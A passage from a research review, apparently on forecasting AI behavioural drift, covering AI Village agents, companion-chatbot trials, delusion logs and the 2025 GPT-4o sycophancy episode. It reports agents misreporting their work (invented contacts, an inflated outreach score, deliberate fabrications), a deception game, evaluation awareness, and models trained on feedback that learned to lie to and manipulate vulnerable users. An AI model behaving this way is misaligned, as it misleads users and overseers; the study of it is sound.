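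Goals also matter, because an agent that spends a week playing chess has little opportunity to mislead charities. Comparing two goals of the same kind helps, but it isn't always enough, because other conditions can change too. In May 2026, AI Village published a post titled *More capable AI, less money raised*. When the agents raised their $2,000 in 2025, viewers helped them in the chat. In 2026, viewers could no longer post there, and the agents had rules against contacting strangers uninvited. Comparing only the totals could wrongly suggest that the agents had become worse at raising money.

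The operators' accounts differ on when viewers left the chat. Binksmith writes that anyone could post until August 2025, while Tekofsky says the agents worked without people in the chat from July. The dataset includes the sender and time of each message, so researchers can look up the last viewer message. People still email the agents occasionally, and the operators send up to four steering messages in a typical week.

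Some changes come from the companies that make the models. In *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*, Kozobarich and Horwitz noticed that both Gemini agents' displayed reasoning had become relaxed and often included the phrase "easy peasy", while their chat messages and memories were as aggrieved as before. They suspect that a smaller model had started summarising the reasoning. If so, a researcher who tracked distress in that text would have measured a change in the summariser. AI Digest can log such a change only if it finds out about it.

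The agents have also changed their own memory systems on request. AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026) describes a one-day goal in May 2026 in which many of them adopted nearly the same layered arrangement of notes. Memories from before and after that day may differ in style just because of this change.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro's recurring complaint

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 April 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro joins the Village |
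| Later in 2025 | It spends two weeks convinced that it is trapped and publishes a plea for help; the staff fix its computer and talk to it |
| 9 December 2025 | Binksmith tells the agents that most of their "bugs" are their own mistakes, and Gemini accepts this in its memory |
| 19 December 2025 | It is paranoid again during a chess tournament |
| First half of 2026 | It writes a "Hostile Environment Manifesto" about an intelligent adversary in the system |
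| By late June 2026 | Other agents talk it round in nine minutes, and the correction is still in its memory a week later |
| November 2026 | It reports that a website's search and filters are "completely broken", then admits that its testing was flawed |

The December relapse has the clearest dates. Gemini had first led the other agents through a week of debugging in which they documented 26 supposed bugs. After Binksmith's explanation, it wrote in its notes that all the failures it had named were "flawed constructs born from my own mistakes". Pillay (2026), writing in *TIME*, found it paranoid again only ten days later, on day 262. On the last day of the tournament, it reported "game-breaking bugs" to the staff, and when they suggested workarounds, it quit.

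So a correction in an agent's notes doesn't guarantee that the agent will act on it. Similarly, the shop agent could find Luna's attendance policy but didn't apply it. After the other agents intervened in 2026, Gemini stopped fighting its adversary and went back to pursuing the Village's goals, but it still misclicked and blamed bugs. A study that measured only whether the correction stayed in memory would have recorded a complete success.

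The November entry comes from a summary by Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI Digest's page, which carries a warning that the summary may contain inaccuracies. The entry is weaker evidence than the earlier ones until someone checks it against the logs.

Researchers don't know how much of this pattern comes from Gemini 2.5 Pro's memory. During a competition to sell merchandise, the agent recorded one interface error after another, and Tekofsky suggests that these notes led it to expect the next misclick to be a bug too. The model may also be prone to such beliefs regardless of its notes. Gemini 3 Pro had its own memory and was similarly suspicious, which suggests that Gemini models share this tendency, although the two agents shared a chat and could have influenced each other. Researchers could compare fresh copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro with copies that have the old error notes. If the fresh copies became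 suspicious just as quickly, the notes would not be the main cause.

It is also unclear whether the complaint counts as drift. If Gemini blamed its tools from its first week, the later episodes are a return to old behaviour. The shift from saying it was trapped to describing an intelligent enemy looks more like drift, because the belief became more elaborate and Gemini stopped pursuing its assigned goals. Rating each week's messages for blame and for belief in an enemy would show whether the two developed separately.

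### How one agent's error becomes everyone's

When the agents were organising their event, OpenAI's o3 claimed to have a list of 93 contacts. The list never existed, but the other agents agreed with o3, and all of them lost more than eight hours to it. The operators removed o3 after months of similar claims, so the later record lacks the Village's most persistent source of false claims.

False claims last longer once agents write them down. While working to reduce global poverty, the agents built a website that checks whether people qualify for benefits and offered it to charities. Kozobarich traces what happened after Heifer International sent a polite rejection, which was probably automated:

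1. The agents treated the reply as proof that their website was useful.
2. They wrote this into memory as something to include in all future outreach.
3. By the end of the campaign, they were telling people that Heifer's teams used it to check the eligibility of more than 100 million potential beneficiaries.

This resembles Lam and colleagues' invented example in which a taste for mild spice became a love of very spicy food. But the Village had several agents, and each could treat another's exaggeration as independent support. Comparing an agent's notes with its earlier ones could miss the error if the claim was already exaggerated when the agent received it. Researchers would have to trace the claim back to Heifer's email.

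Corrections from people don't always help. The agents once spent a day looking for a document they had hallucinated. When people told them it didn't exist, they took this as gaslighting, and an agent later described the episode in a Village history as a time when they had trusted their collective experience. They had mistaken the logs of their search for proof that the document existed.

AI Digest has run one small experiment on the effect of the chat. In a contest to play video games, agents announced which games they were winning, and others switched to those games and scored higher. When the operators repeated the contest without shared information, agents kept playing the games they had started with. This is better evidence that the chat causes agents to copy each other than the poverty campaign can provide, because the operators compared runs with and without the chat. But the shared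 information was useful, and false claims may spread differently.

### Newer models and changed agents

Most of the improvement Tekofsky reports came from new models, so it isn't evidence that any agent changed during its stay. Unlike o3, GPT-5.2 didn't abandon goals for spreadsheets or imagine a budget. Gemini 3 Pro persisted through setbacks that had made Gemini 2.5 Pro give up. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 15 chess games in the time Sonnet 3.7 took to complete eight.

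Tekofsky's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* describes a clearer case of change within an agent. In this game, secret saboteurs had to slip a reference to eggs into shared code without getting caught. Only Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 succeeded, each on its second try, after seeing earlier attempts. Two successes could easily be luck, and since the game called for deception, learning to deceive in it wasn't drift. The case still means that a compressed village should preserve what agents remember between attempts.

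The village ran one instance of each model, with one partial exception, which makes it hard to separate a model's character from its history. The exception was a second Claude Opus 4.5 that ran on Claude Code. Binksmith writes that the team noticed no major difference in competence over four months. But according to AI Digest, the second copy sent 8.2 chat messages an hour and the first sent 6.1. The first also gave other agents more instructions than it received, while the second received more than it gave. A forecast that missed an agent's message rate by a third might therefore be about as accurate as using one copy of a model to predict another. Part of the gap may come from the different scaffolds, so chance alone may produce less variation.

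Newer agents also suspect more often that they are in a test. Gemini 3 Pro once gave the correct date in its reasoning and added "in this simulation". Evaluation awareness can therefore affect both the deployment record and the compressed run, and researchers should measure it in each.

### Why agents' reports need checking

AI Digest advises researchers to treat an agent's account of its work as a claim and check it against the screenshots. Kozobarich and Horwitz describe a case where this check would have shown what happened. Gemini 2.5 Pro imagined a chat icon on its toolbar, clicked where it thought the icon was and opened the calculator. The incident became known in the Village as the "chat-to-calculator bug", so someone who read only the chat might have counted it as a software fault.

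DeepSeek-V3.2 doesn't process images and works by typing commands, so its output has to be compared with its tool logs and outside evidence instead of screenshots. The Stochastic Parrot's *An AI Agent's Outreach Score Went From 35 to 98* (2026) made this comparison for a week in September when the agent was supposed to build relationships with open-source maintainers. DeepSeek reported that its relationship score rose from 35 to 98.2 out of 100 in under four hours. Its logs contained no outside replies from that period, and it had credited seven comments that two other accounts wrote before its own. It later cut the score to about 30.

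The logs weren't complete evidence either. They recorded links to three GitHub comments, but none of the links worked, and the site couldn't establish who had removed the comments or why. An AI model wrote the article, so researchers should repeat its checks before relying on them. Still, anyone who accepted DeepSeek's chat messages without checking them would have recorded a sudden improvement in its work.

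AI Digest's staff have searched for deliberate deception on a larger scale. They reviewed 109,000 summaries of agents' reasoning and found 64 cases, about 6 in 10,000, in which an agent expressed an intention to make something up and then did so. Tekofsky notes that agents also made false claims without any such sign, as when o3 invented placeholder data and later forgot that it was fake. The 64 cases are therefore a poor estimate of how often agents misreport. They are also too few to reveal gradual drift. A comparison of the earlier and later halves of the summaries would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change only if the rate roughly doubled.

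Published statistics need checking too. AI Digest's page on Gemini 2.5 Pro gives the model's message rate as 21 an hour in one place and 1.6 in another. These figures may cover different periods or kinds of message, but treating them as the same measure would produce an apparent thirteenfold change. The dataset's daily summaries have a different weakness, because a language model wrote them without access to what happened inside the computer sessions.

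### What a compressed village could predict

Running the agents without breaks would take less time but use the same amount of computing. Binksmith put the cost at about $10,000 a month in June 2026, so 19 repeats of one month would cost about $190,000. A laboratory could start with three or four agents and forecast a few quantities that researchers can count in the record.

- **Time to relapse after a correction.** The laboratory would give copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro its memory from just after the other agents' nine-minute intervention, then count the active hours until they next blame an adversary for their own mistakes. The December relapse took at most eight working days, or roughly 30 to 40 active hours and 150 to 200 notes. The no-change baseline predicts that the correction holds. Whoever makes the forecast should not have looked at the later logs.
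- **Reach of a false claim.** The forecast would give the share of agents that repeat a claim one, four and eight active hours after it first appears, and how long they take to withdraw it. Researchers should test it on every false claim they can identify in a chosen month, including those that nobody repeated. Testing it only on famous cases such as o3's contact list would favour a simulation in which every error spreads.
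- **Unsupported reports of success.** For each agent, researchers would count how many of its claims to have finished something lack support in the screenshots or tool output. They would do this month by month, within a period when the scaffolding stayed the same. The compressed village would have to predict the later months better than the agent's first-month rate does.

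## Observation: assistants with lasting memory and companion apps

Agents in the AI Village mostly talk to one another, whereas a personal assistant or companion app talks mainly to one person, sometimes for months. Its record could therefore show how an agent drifts under a single user's influence. Outsiders seldom see such records because they also document the user's private life.

The records are also hard to interpret. An assistant might flatter its user more in March than in January because its memory of the user changed its replies, because the user started asking about personal plans instead of spreadsheets, or because the company switched to a warmer model. To separate the effect of memory from the other two, researchers could ask the same version of the model the same questions, once with the January memory and once with the March memory. Any difference beyond chance would come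 from the memory.

### One assistant and one operator

The most detailed log of this kind comes from Springdrift, an assistant that one operator used on 19 days out of 23. It communicated over the web and by email, passed jobs to specialist agents, called tools 3,797 times and kept a running record of its work with 494 entries. If each entry counts as one interaction, Springdrift took about three days of use to pass 73 interactions, the median at which Rath's simulated workflows became unstable.

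But the software was still under development. The deployment used seven models, and the developer adjusted the thresholds of the assistant's safety checks while it ran. Those checks rejected or demanded changes to 37 per cent of what they examined, which *Springdrift* attributes to this development work. If the assistant became more cautious during the run, we couldn't tell whether the cause was its memory or the developer's changes.

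A language model writes the log entries, 77.5 per cent of which are rated as successes, so a rising success rate could mean better work or more generous ratings. Every prompt also shows the assistant the time, its recent success rate and its latest failures, so a bad week might make it more hesitant the next week. A compressed rerun would therefore need a believable clock and history of successes. A laboratory could also change only the displayed success rate to see how the assistant reacts.

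A tool let the specialist agents ask the operator for help, but a software fault made their requests reach the main agent as if the operator had typed them. The assistant noticed odd turns in its conversations and worked out the cause, and the developer replaced the tool. Until then, a researcher reading the logs could have blamed the operator for messages that came from other agents.

This is one of five episodes that the developer picked by hand after a keyword search found 98 entries about diagnosing problems. The five episodes show what the assistant could do, but not how often it did so or whether it improved. The software includes a detector for drift in the agent's character, but the developer has not evaluated the detector.

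### Real histories and sycophancy

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to comparing January with March. It draws on two weeks of conversations from 38 students at American colleges. Each student used GPT-4.1 Mini in a single continuous conversation and made 90 queries on average.

The researchers then asked five models ten new questions, with and without these histories. Each question described a personal dispute and asked whether the writer had been wrong. The disputes came from Reddit posts whose readers had decided that the writer was at fault, so a reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the writer had done anything wrong.

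The models answered under four conditions: with no history, with unrelated conversations of the same length, with a student's own conversations, and with a memory profile, which is a summary of the student that a model wrote from those conversations. The table shows the results for three of the models, with increases in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic replies with no history | Unrelated conversations | Student's own conversations | Memory profile |
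|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 per cent | +9 | +12 | +45 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73 per cent | +5 | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61 per cent | +15 | +25 | No significant change |

Claude Sonnet 4 started at 36 per cent and rose by 2 points with the conversations and by 33 points with the profile. GPT-5.1 didn't change significantly with either.

For Gemini and GPT-4.1 Mini, unrelated text had almost the same effect as a student's own conversations. A laboratory that only wants to measure how a long conversation affects these models might therefore be able to use unrelated text. But it would badly underestimate sycophancy in a product that summarises its users in a profile, because the profile had about four times the effect of the conversations it came from.

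The models received the profile with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues suspect that such instructions increase sycophancy more than the information about the user does. Giving the models the same instruction with a stranger's profile would help test this. If sycophancy rose just as much, the operator's prompt would be the main cause, and an assistant could become sycophantic without learning anything about its user.

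The numbers are also less certain than they look. Each rise is a regression estimate for students who were neither men nor liberals, and only eight of the 38 students fit that description. Gender and politics made no significant difference, so the estimates may hold for the other students too. Llama's figures are the weakest, because the researchers discarded 55 per cent of the unrelated histories and 38 per cent of the real ones after the model replied with gibberish.

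In a second test, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini explained political issues, and the students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views. Adding a student's history made no significant difference on average. But the better a model could infer the student's politics from the history, the closer its explanations came to the student's views. Each one-step improvement in the model's understanding raised the match by 0.20 points for Claude and 0.12 for GPT-4.1 Mini, on a four-point scale. Filler about unrelated subjects could not reproduce this effect because it contains no political views to infer. A laboratory study of this kind of sycophancy would need simulated users with consistent beliefs that they reveal gradually.

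The tests used only the complete two-week histories, so they don't show whether sycophancy grew from day to day. The software built each profile in steps of 5,000 tokens, or about seven steps for an average student, so researchers could check this by repeating the ten questions after each step. If a few biased memories are enough to raise sycophancy, as in Dabas and colleagues' experiments, it would jump at one of the early steps and then level off.

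### Trials with people who chat every day

Studies of companionship usually measure changes in the person. The largest trial, by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports on the 981 people who completed it. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

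On average, participants hardly changed. Loneliness fell by about 0.02 on a scale from 1 to 4, and contact with other people fell by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 5. Both changes were statistically significant, but the study had no group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain them.

People who chatted for longer each day ended the trial lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable. The researchers did not assign chat time, though, and people who were becoming lonelier may have turned to the chatbot more. The comparison between voice and text is stronger evidence because the researchers assigned the format at random. Emotional dependence, on a scale from 1 to 5, ended 0.07 points lower with the neutral voice than with text, and 0.11 points lower with the engaging voice. These differences don't reflect random assignment alone, because the analysis adjusts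 for daily use, which the assigned format itself affected. People spent 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text.

The timing of the questionnaires could hide early changes. Fang and colleagues first measured dependence at the end of the first week, so anyone who became attached within days would appear to have been attached from the start. Participants who had used companion apps such as Replika or Character.AI before the trial were more dependent by the end, but the trial did not observe those habits forming.

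Dropouts are another problem. The trial recruited 2,539 people (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*), but fewer than two in five completed it. People who found the chatbot dull or upsetting may have left early.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) provides the missing control group. It assigned some people to chat with Replika, one of the best-known companion apps, and others to play word games, which separates the effect of a companion from that of doing something on a screen every day. Four weeks after the experiment ended, the researchers checked who was still using the chatbot or playing the games without being asked. Continued use is a good target for a forecast because researchers can count it, whereas questionnaires depend on how people describe themselves. But people assigned to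 a companion app may react differently from people who sought one out.

In an OpenAI study, Phang's team also tracked about 6,000 people who chose to use ChatGPT's voice mode heavily, following them for up to three months. Automated classifiers marked each conversation for emotional signs, such as affection, pet names or requests for support. The researchers then fitted a straight line to the daily rate of these signs for each user who had been active on at least 14 days.

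Most users' lines were flat or sloped downwards, but a few sloped upwards. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the chatbot or something else in these people's lives caused the rise. Some of the slopes may not reflect real change. Fitting lines to noisy daily rates produces a few steep slopes in both directions even if nobody changes. Users also entered the sample on a day when they ranked among the 1,000 heaviest users, which was probably an unusual day for many of them, so some decline afterwards is expected.

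The distribution across users is more informative than the average. For most of the emotional signs, the classifiers flagged fewer than 1 per cent of a typical heavy user's conversations, but for a few people they flagged more than half. A compressed experiment that simulates one average user would therefore miss most of the emotional use.

### Logs of delusional conversations

The best-documented long relationships with chatbots went badly. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people whose conversations with chatbots had harmed them, one of whom died by suicide. The average log has about 20,600 messages. Participants in the four-week trial exchanged only around 300 each, so the trial provides little evidence about conversations this long.

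The researchers defined 28 behaviours and had a Gemini model label every message for them. By these labels, 15.5 per cent of users' messages showed delusional thinking, and the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient in 21.2 per cent of its messages. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express it too within the next three messages. Conversations went on more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages, although people already absorbed in a conversation may write more messages of both kinds.

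Some of the published figures conflict. The paper puts sycophancy at more than 70 per cent of chatbot messages in one place and more than 80 per cent in another. It also gives both 17 and 33 per cent as the share of cases in which the chatbot encouraged users' violent thoughts. The lower figure may be the share in which the chatbot discouraged violence, which was 16.7 per cent. Because the two figures for encouragement differ by about a factor of two, anyone who tests forecasts against this record should recalculate the rates from the labels.

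Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used the same 19 people's logs to estimate who was influencing whom. Their model predicts whether the next message will endorse a delusion:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta_{\text{own}}\,z_{\text{own}} + \beta_{\text{other}}\,z_{\text{other}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the message endorses a delusion, and $\alpha$ sets the speaker's usual rate. Each $z$ is a running total of the earlier delusional messages from one side of the conversation. The total is multiplied by $e^{-\lambda}$ each turn, so its half-life is $\ln 2/\lambda$ turns. Each $\beta$ sets how strongly that total affects $p$.

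| Influence | Strength (β) | Half-life in turns | Average effect on log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on person | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Person on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A person's delusional message affects the chatbot strongly but briefly. The chatbot's own earlier replies affect it for longer, and on average they roughly triple the odds that its next reply endorses a delusion (an increase of 1.09 in log-odds). The average effect of people's earlier messages on their own later ones is smaller, at 0.39. The strength and half-life of this self-influence are similar for chatbots and people, so they explain little of the gap. Most of it arises because the chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6 per cent of their messages and the people in 15.3 per cent, which gave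 the chatbots more delusional text to build on.

Mehta and colleagues describe this as evidence about timing, not proof of cause. Two delusional replies in a row may simply mean the conversation stayed on the same subject. The labelling could also exaggerate the effect. The labelling model was given the three previous messages along with each one it labelled, so a delusional passage might lead it to label a harmless reply that followed as delusional.

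If the estimates are roughly right, a compressed experiment should be able to skip the hours between messages without harm, because the influence of a delusional reply fades with the number of turns. After ten turns, the reply has lost about 94 per cent of its direct effect on later replies. A delusion that lasts for months therefore needs something to keep renewing it, such as a steady supply of new delusional messages, a stored memory or the person's own conviction. A laboratory experiment could reproduce the turn-by-turn pattern perfectly and still miss what makes the person return to the conversation the next day.

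### A year of conversations with Claude

Anthropic can see far more conversations than any outside researcher, but its largest study did not follow individual people. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 in *Who's in Charge?*. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that the assistant might distort the user's beliefs, make value judgments on the user's behalf or take over personal decisions.

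Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, and in 0.048 per cent the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software development. A company's overall rate could therefore rise just because more people began asking for relationship advice.

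Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers studied the longer trend using more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before, but the rise was spread over several months. It also appeared within the high-risk subjects, so a change of subject can't fully explain it.

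A change in who leaves ratings could produce the same trend. Suppose 50 of 1,000 rated conversations show this potential, and 300 of the others are complaints about simple mistakes. If a better model eliminates those mistakes and the complaints about them, the share rises from 5 per cent to 7.1 per cent, even though the troubling conversations and the people in them are the same. Sharma and colleagues consider this kind of shift a plausible explanation, along with changes in the model and in how openly users talk about their problems.

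Running the old and new models on the same stored messages would help separate these causes. If Sonnet 4 gave disempowering replies to messages from early 2025 no more often than its predecessor did, the rise would probably have come from the users or from the choice of conversations to rate.

The ratings also matter for experiments on retraining. Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with disempowerment potential more often than to conversations in general. Anthropic's own preference model scores replies during training. When the researchers used it to pick the best of up to 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts, the share of disempowering replies hardly changed. A laboratory that trained on users' thumbs-up ratings might therefore predict drift where one that used this preference model would predict none. To forecast what will happen to a real product, a laboratory would have to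 know which reward the company uses.

### Personas that outlast a conversation

Some users try to stop their companion from changing. One user in Moore and colleagues' study asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality despite the company's safeguards. The chatbot wrote one, and the user pasted it into new conversations and kept revising it. Others used coded messages to check that a new session still contained "their" chatbot. On Claude.ai, Sharma's team found users who kept "memory files" with a companion's name, its anniversaries and a shared history.

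These texts work as a memory that the person and the chatbot write together. In Springdrift, the operator writes the rules for the agent's character and the agent writes only its notes. An agent allowed to edit its own persona file could change its character without a user's help. Such a file normally goes into every prompt, so a single edit would affect all later sessions, while an ordinary note has an effect only when the software retrieves it.

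This kind of drift should be fairly easy to test if someone has kept the old versions of the persona. Springdrift's software regularly saves copies of its files, and the chat logs contain each message the user pasted. A laboratory could give one fixed model each version in turn, with no other history, and ask the same questions every time. If the answers changed from version to version, the persona text would be enough to cause the drift; otherwise, the cause would have to be elsewhere in the history or in the model.

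### Predictions for each record

A compressed experiment could make a different prediction for each of these records.

| Record | Prediction from a compressed run | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Springdrift's log | Behaviour becomes less stable within about 73 interactions | Steady behaviour over a longer stretch with one model and fixed thresholds |
| Students' histories | Sycophancy jumps at an early step of the memory profile | A gradual rise over all seven or so steps |
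| Four-week trial | Simulated heavy users become dependent and light users hardly change | Similar changes at every level of use |
| Replika experiment | A certain share of users carry on for four weeks after the end | A share no closer to the forecast than to the rate for word games |
| Heavy voice users | Emotional signs rise in a few users and stay level in most | A similar rise in most users |
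| Delusion logs | The chatbot's influence on itself outlasts the user's influence on it | The opposite order in logs from new donors |
| Rated Claude conversations | The new models alone produce most of the rise in 2025 | Old and new models respond alike to the same messages |

Several of these outcomes are already public, so a laboratory that predicted them now would be making a hindcast. It could make a forecast for logs from new donors or for later months of ratings. In the trial, a prediction of no change is almost perfect for the average participant, so a simulation would add something only if it were right about the heaviest users.

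### Limits on what outsiders can check

The 19 delusion logs come from people who felt harmed, or from their families, who still had the conversations and were willing to share them. The researchers left out logs without signs of delusion. These records can show how such conversations develop, but not how often an ordinary conversation turns into one. As with hindcasts of famous failures, a fair test would also need logs from equally heavy users who came to no harm.

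Unrecorded updates make it hard to tell what caused a change in behaviour. Moore's team could not establish which model nine of the 19 people had used. Even knowing the model's name is not enough, because OpenAI's April 2025 update changed GPT-4o's behaviour without changing its name. A user who saw their companion become more affectionate that month might attribute the change to their growing friendship. In OpenAI's survey, heavy users reported slightly more distress than others when the model's voice or personality changed, so a study that corrects only for the new model's style would miss the user's reaction to it. Users can't supply the dates of these updates, so the companies would have to publish them, as AI Digest does for the Village.

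Privacy is the hardest limit to remove. Moore's team will not release the full logs, and the students' individual queries are confidential, so outsiders can't feed either set of histories to a new model. OpenAI's study of voice users suggests a partial solution, because it followed people for months while storing only the classifiers' labels. Mehta's team similarly plans to release a label for each message without the text. That would let others check the half-lives or compare the sequence of labels with a compressed run. But the release will leave out the timestamps, so a laboratory could match the number of messages without knowing whether they spanned a weekend or half a year.

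## The 2025 GPT-4o sycophancy episode and laboratory attempts to reproduce it

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI disclosed when it had changed the model and why, which companies rarely do, so a laboratory can make similar changes to another model and test whether it also becomes sycophantic.

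### What happened in April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates. The company began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

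The new version praised people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that a user jokingly proposed opening a café that would serve soggy cereal, and ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential".

OpenAI trains its chat models first on example answers and then with reinforcement learning. In the second stage, the model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, changed how the model used memory, and brought in fresher data. OpenAI thinks each change looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company had seen memory make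 sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it does so broadly.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a simpler finding from inside the company, that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. The two accounts are compatible but lead to different experiments. If the simpler one is right, user feedback alone should reproduce the change.

OpenAI's checks before release were mostly favorable, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives different users different versions, the small number of users who tried the update liked it. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the update was one of a handful of candidates in that test, and people who got it were more likely to return to ChatGPT every day. Some expert testers said the update felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the quantitative results.

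Users' approval therefore shaped the result twice, first through the reward and then through the choice of candidate. The second effect can be considerable. Suppose OpenAI had compared five candidates whose sycophancy and popularity both followed normal distributions, with a correlation of 0.5 between them. The most popular candidate would on average be 0.58 standard deviations more sycophantic than the typical one, even if training had used no user feedback. A laboratory that trains only one model will miss this selection effect.

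The GPT-4o episode happened in one training update, so it isn't an example of slow drift. It can test whether laboratories can reproduce a change that comes from retraining on users' reactions, but not how time in a compressed experiment maps to time in deployment, because a single step gives no curve of change over time to match.

The version that OpenAI restored is also a poor baseline. The company called it more balanced, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and the restored March version was one of those updates. Both descriptions may be right if the March version was sycophantic and the April version was more so. Two updates in the same direction would look a little more like drift than a single update would.

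### What a reproduction would have to match

| Feature | In April 2025 | Matching result in a laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | GPT-4o became more sycophantic | Adding a user-feedback reward raises sycophancy above that of the same training without it |
| Rising approval | A/B users liked the update and returned more often | Ratings from ordinary users rise along with sycophancy |
| Tests that miss it | Offline tests looked good | The developer's usual tests look good too |
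| Interacting causes | Feedback, memory and fresher data may have combined | The changes together do what none of them does alone |
| Size | Users complained right away | Ordinary users notice the difference |
| Speed | One update was enough | One round of training is enough |

OpenAI's two accounts don't include the rate of sycophancy for either version or the length of the training, so the size and speed of the change are the hardest to score. A laboratory result in which sycophancy increases while user approval rises and the usual tests look good would be much better evidence than one that shows only an increase in sycophancy.

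OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, so a fair set of hindcasts could also cover the uneventful updates.

### A warning from simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, published their experiment in November 2024, five months before the update. They can't have adjusted it to fit the outcome, which is the main weakness of hindcasts. They trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in repeated rounds:

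1. The model replies to simulated users in situations that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote.
2. A second language model plays the user and rates each conversation. Especially good ratings become a thumbs-up and especially bad ones a thumbs-down.
3. An algorithm called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) adjusts the weights so that the liked replies become more likely and the disliked ones less likely.
4. The updated model starts the next round, until the ratings stop rising.

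KTO suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback because it can learn from individual replies rated good or bad. Many other methods need a choice between two replies to the same prompt, which a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down doesn't provide.

| Setting | What the simulated users rated highly | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like talks | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage it |
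| Booking a trip | Not hearing that the booking had failed | To lie about it, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky action | Enjoying the action afterwards | To leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

At first, the model behaved safely in almost all of these settings, although it already agreed with many political opinions. It learned the harmful behaviours within a few rounds, and they became more extreme as training continued. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also learned these behaviours.

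In a second version of the therapy setting, only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful encouragement, and the rest rewarded sound advice. The model learned to recognise the vulnerable 2 per cent from their background descriptions and gave harmful encouragement only to them. Averages hide this kind of behaviour, because even if the model misled every vulnerable user, a test with 1,000 typical users would include only about 20 bad conversations. A test whose questions contain no personal details might include none.

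Williams and colleagues ran two standard sycophancy tests and one toxicity test on the trained models. The scores often hardly changed, and in the 2 per cent version they didn't change at all, so even the sycophancy tests didn't detect the problem. This resembles April 2025 only loosely, because OpenAI missed the problem then by not testing for sycophancy. The April flattery was so open that one of these tests would probably have detected it. A subtler update might pass the sycophancy tests that OpenAI has since promised to run.

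As one remedy, the researchers mixed in examples from safety datasets, which play a role similar to the primary reward in OpenAI's explanation. In the therapy setting, this did little to reduce the harm, even when safety examples made up three quarters of the data, but it improved scores on the standard tests. They also had another model filter out harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, this stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the trained model learned to steer users away from booking instead.

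The simulated users are the experiment's main weakness. The researchers chose settings where they expected trouble and wrote users who would reward it, so the rise in approval was partly a result of the design. They argue that the 2 per cent result makes this less serious, since a few such users are enough to produce the behaviour. That is reasonable for harm to vulnerable people, but the April update made GPT-4o flatter almost everyone. The experiment correctly predicted the direction of the change, but not its size, its date or the product affected.

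### How approval turns into agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain mathematically when training on people's preferences will make a model more sycophantic. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first fits a reward to people's choices between replies and then trains the model to raise it. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting version. If the training worked perfectly, the new probability of a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ would be

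$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $\beta$ sets how hard training pushes, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Consider a user who states a false belief. In the simplest case, every reply that agrees gets the same reward, and every reply that corrects the user gets a reward lower by $\Delta$. If the model agreed with probability $p$ before training and $p'$ afterwards, then

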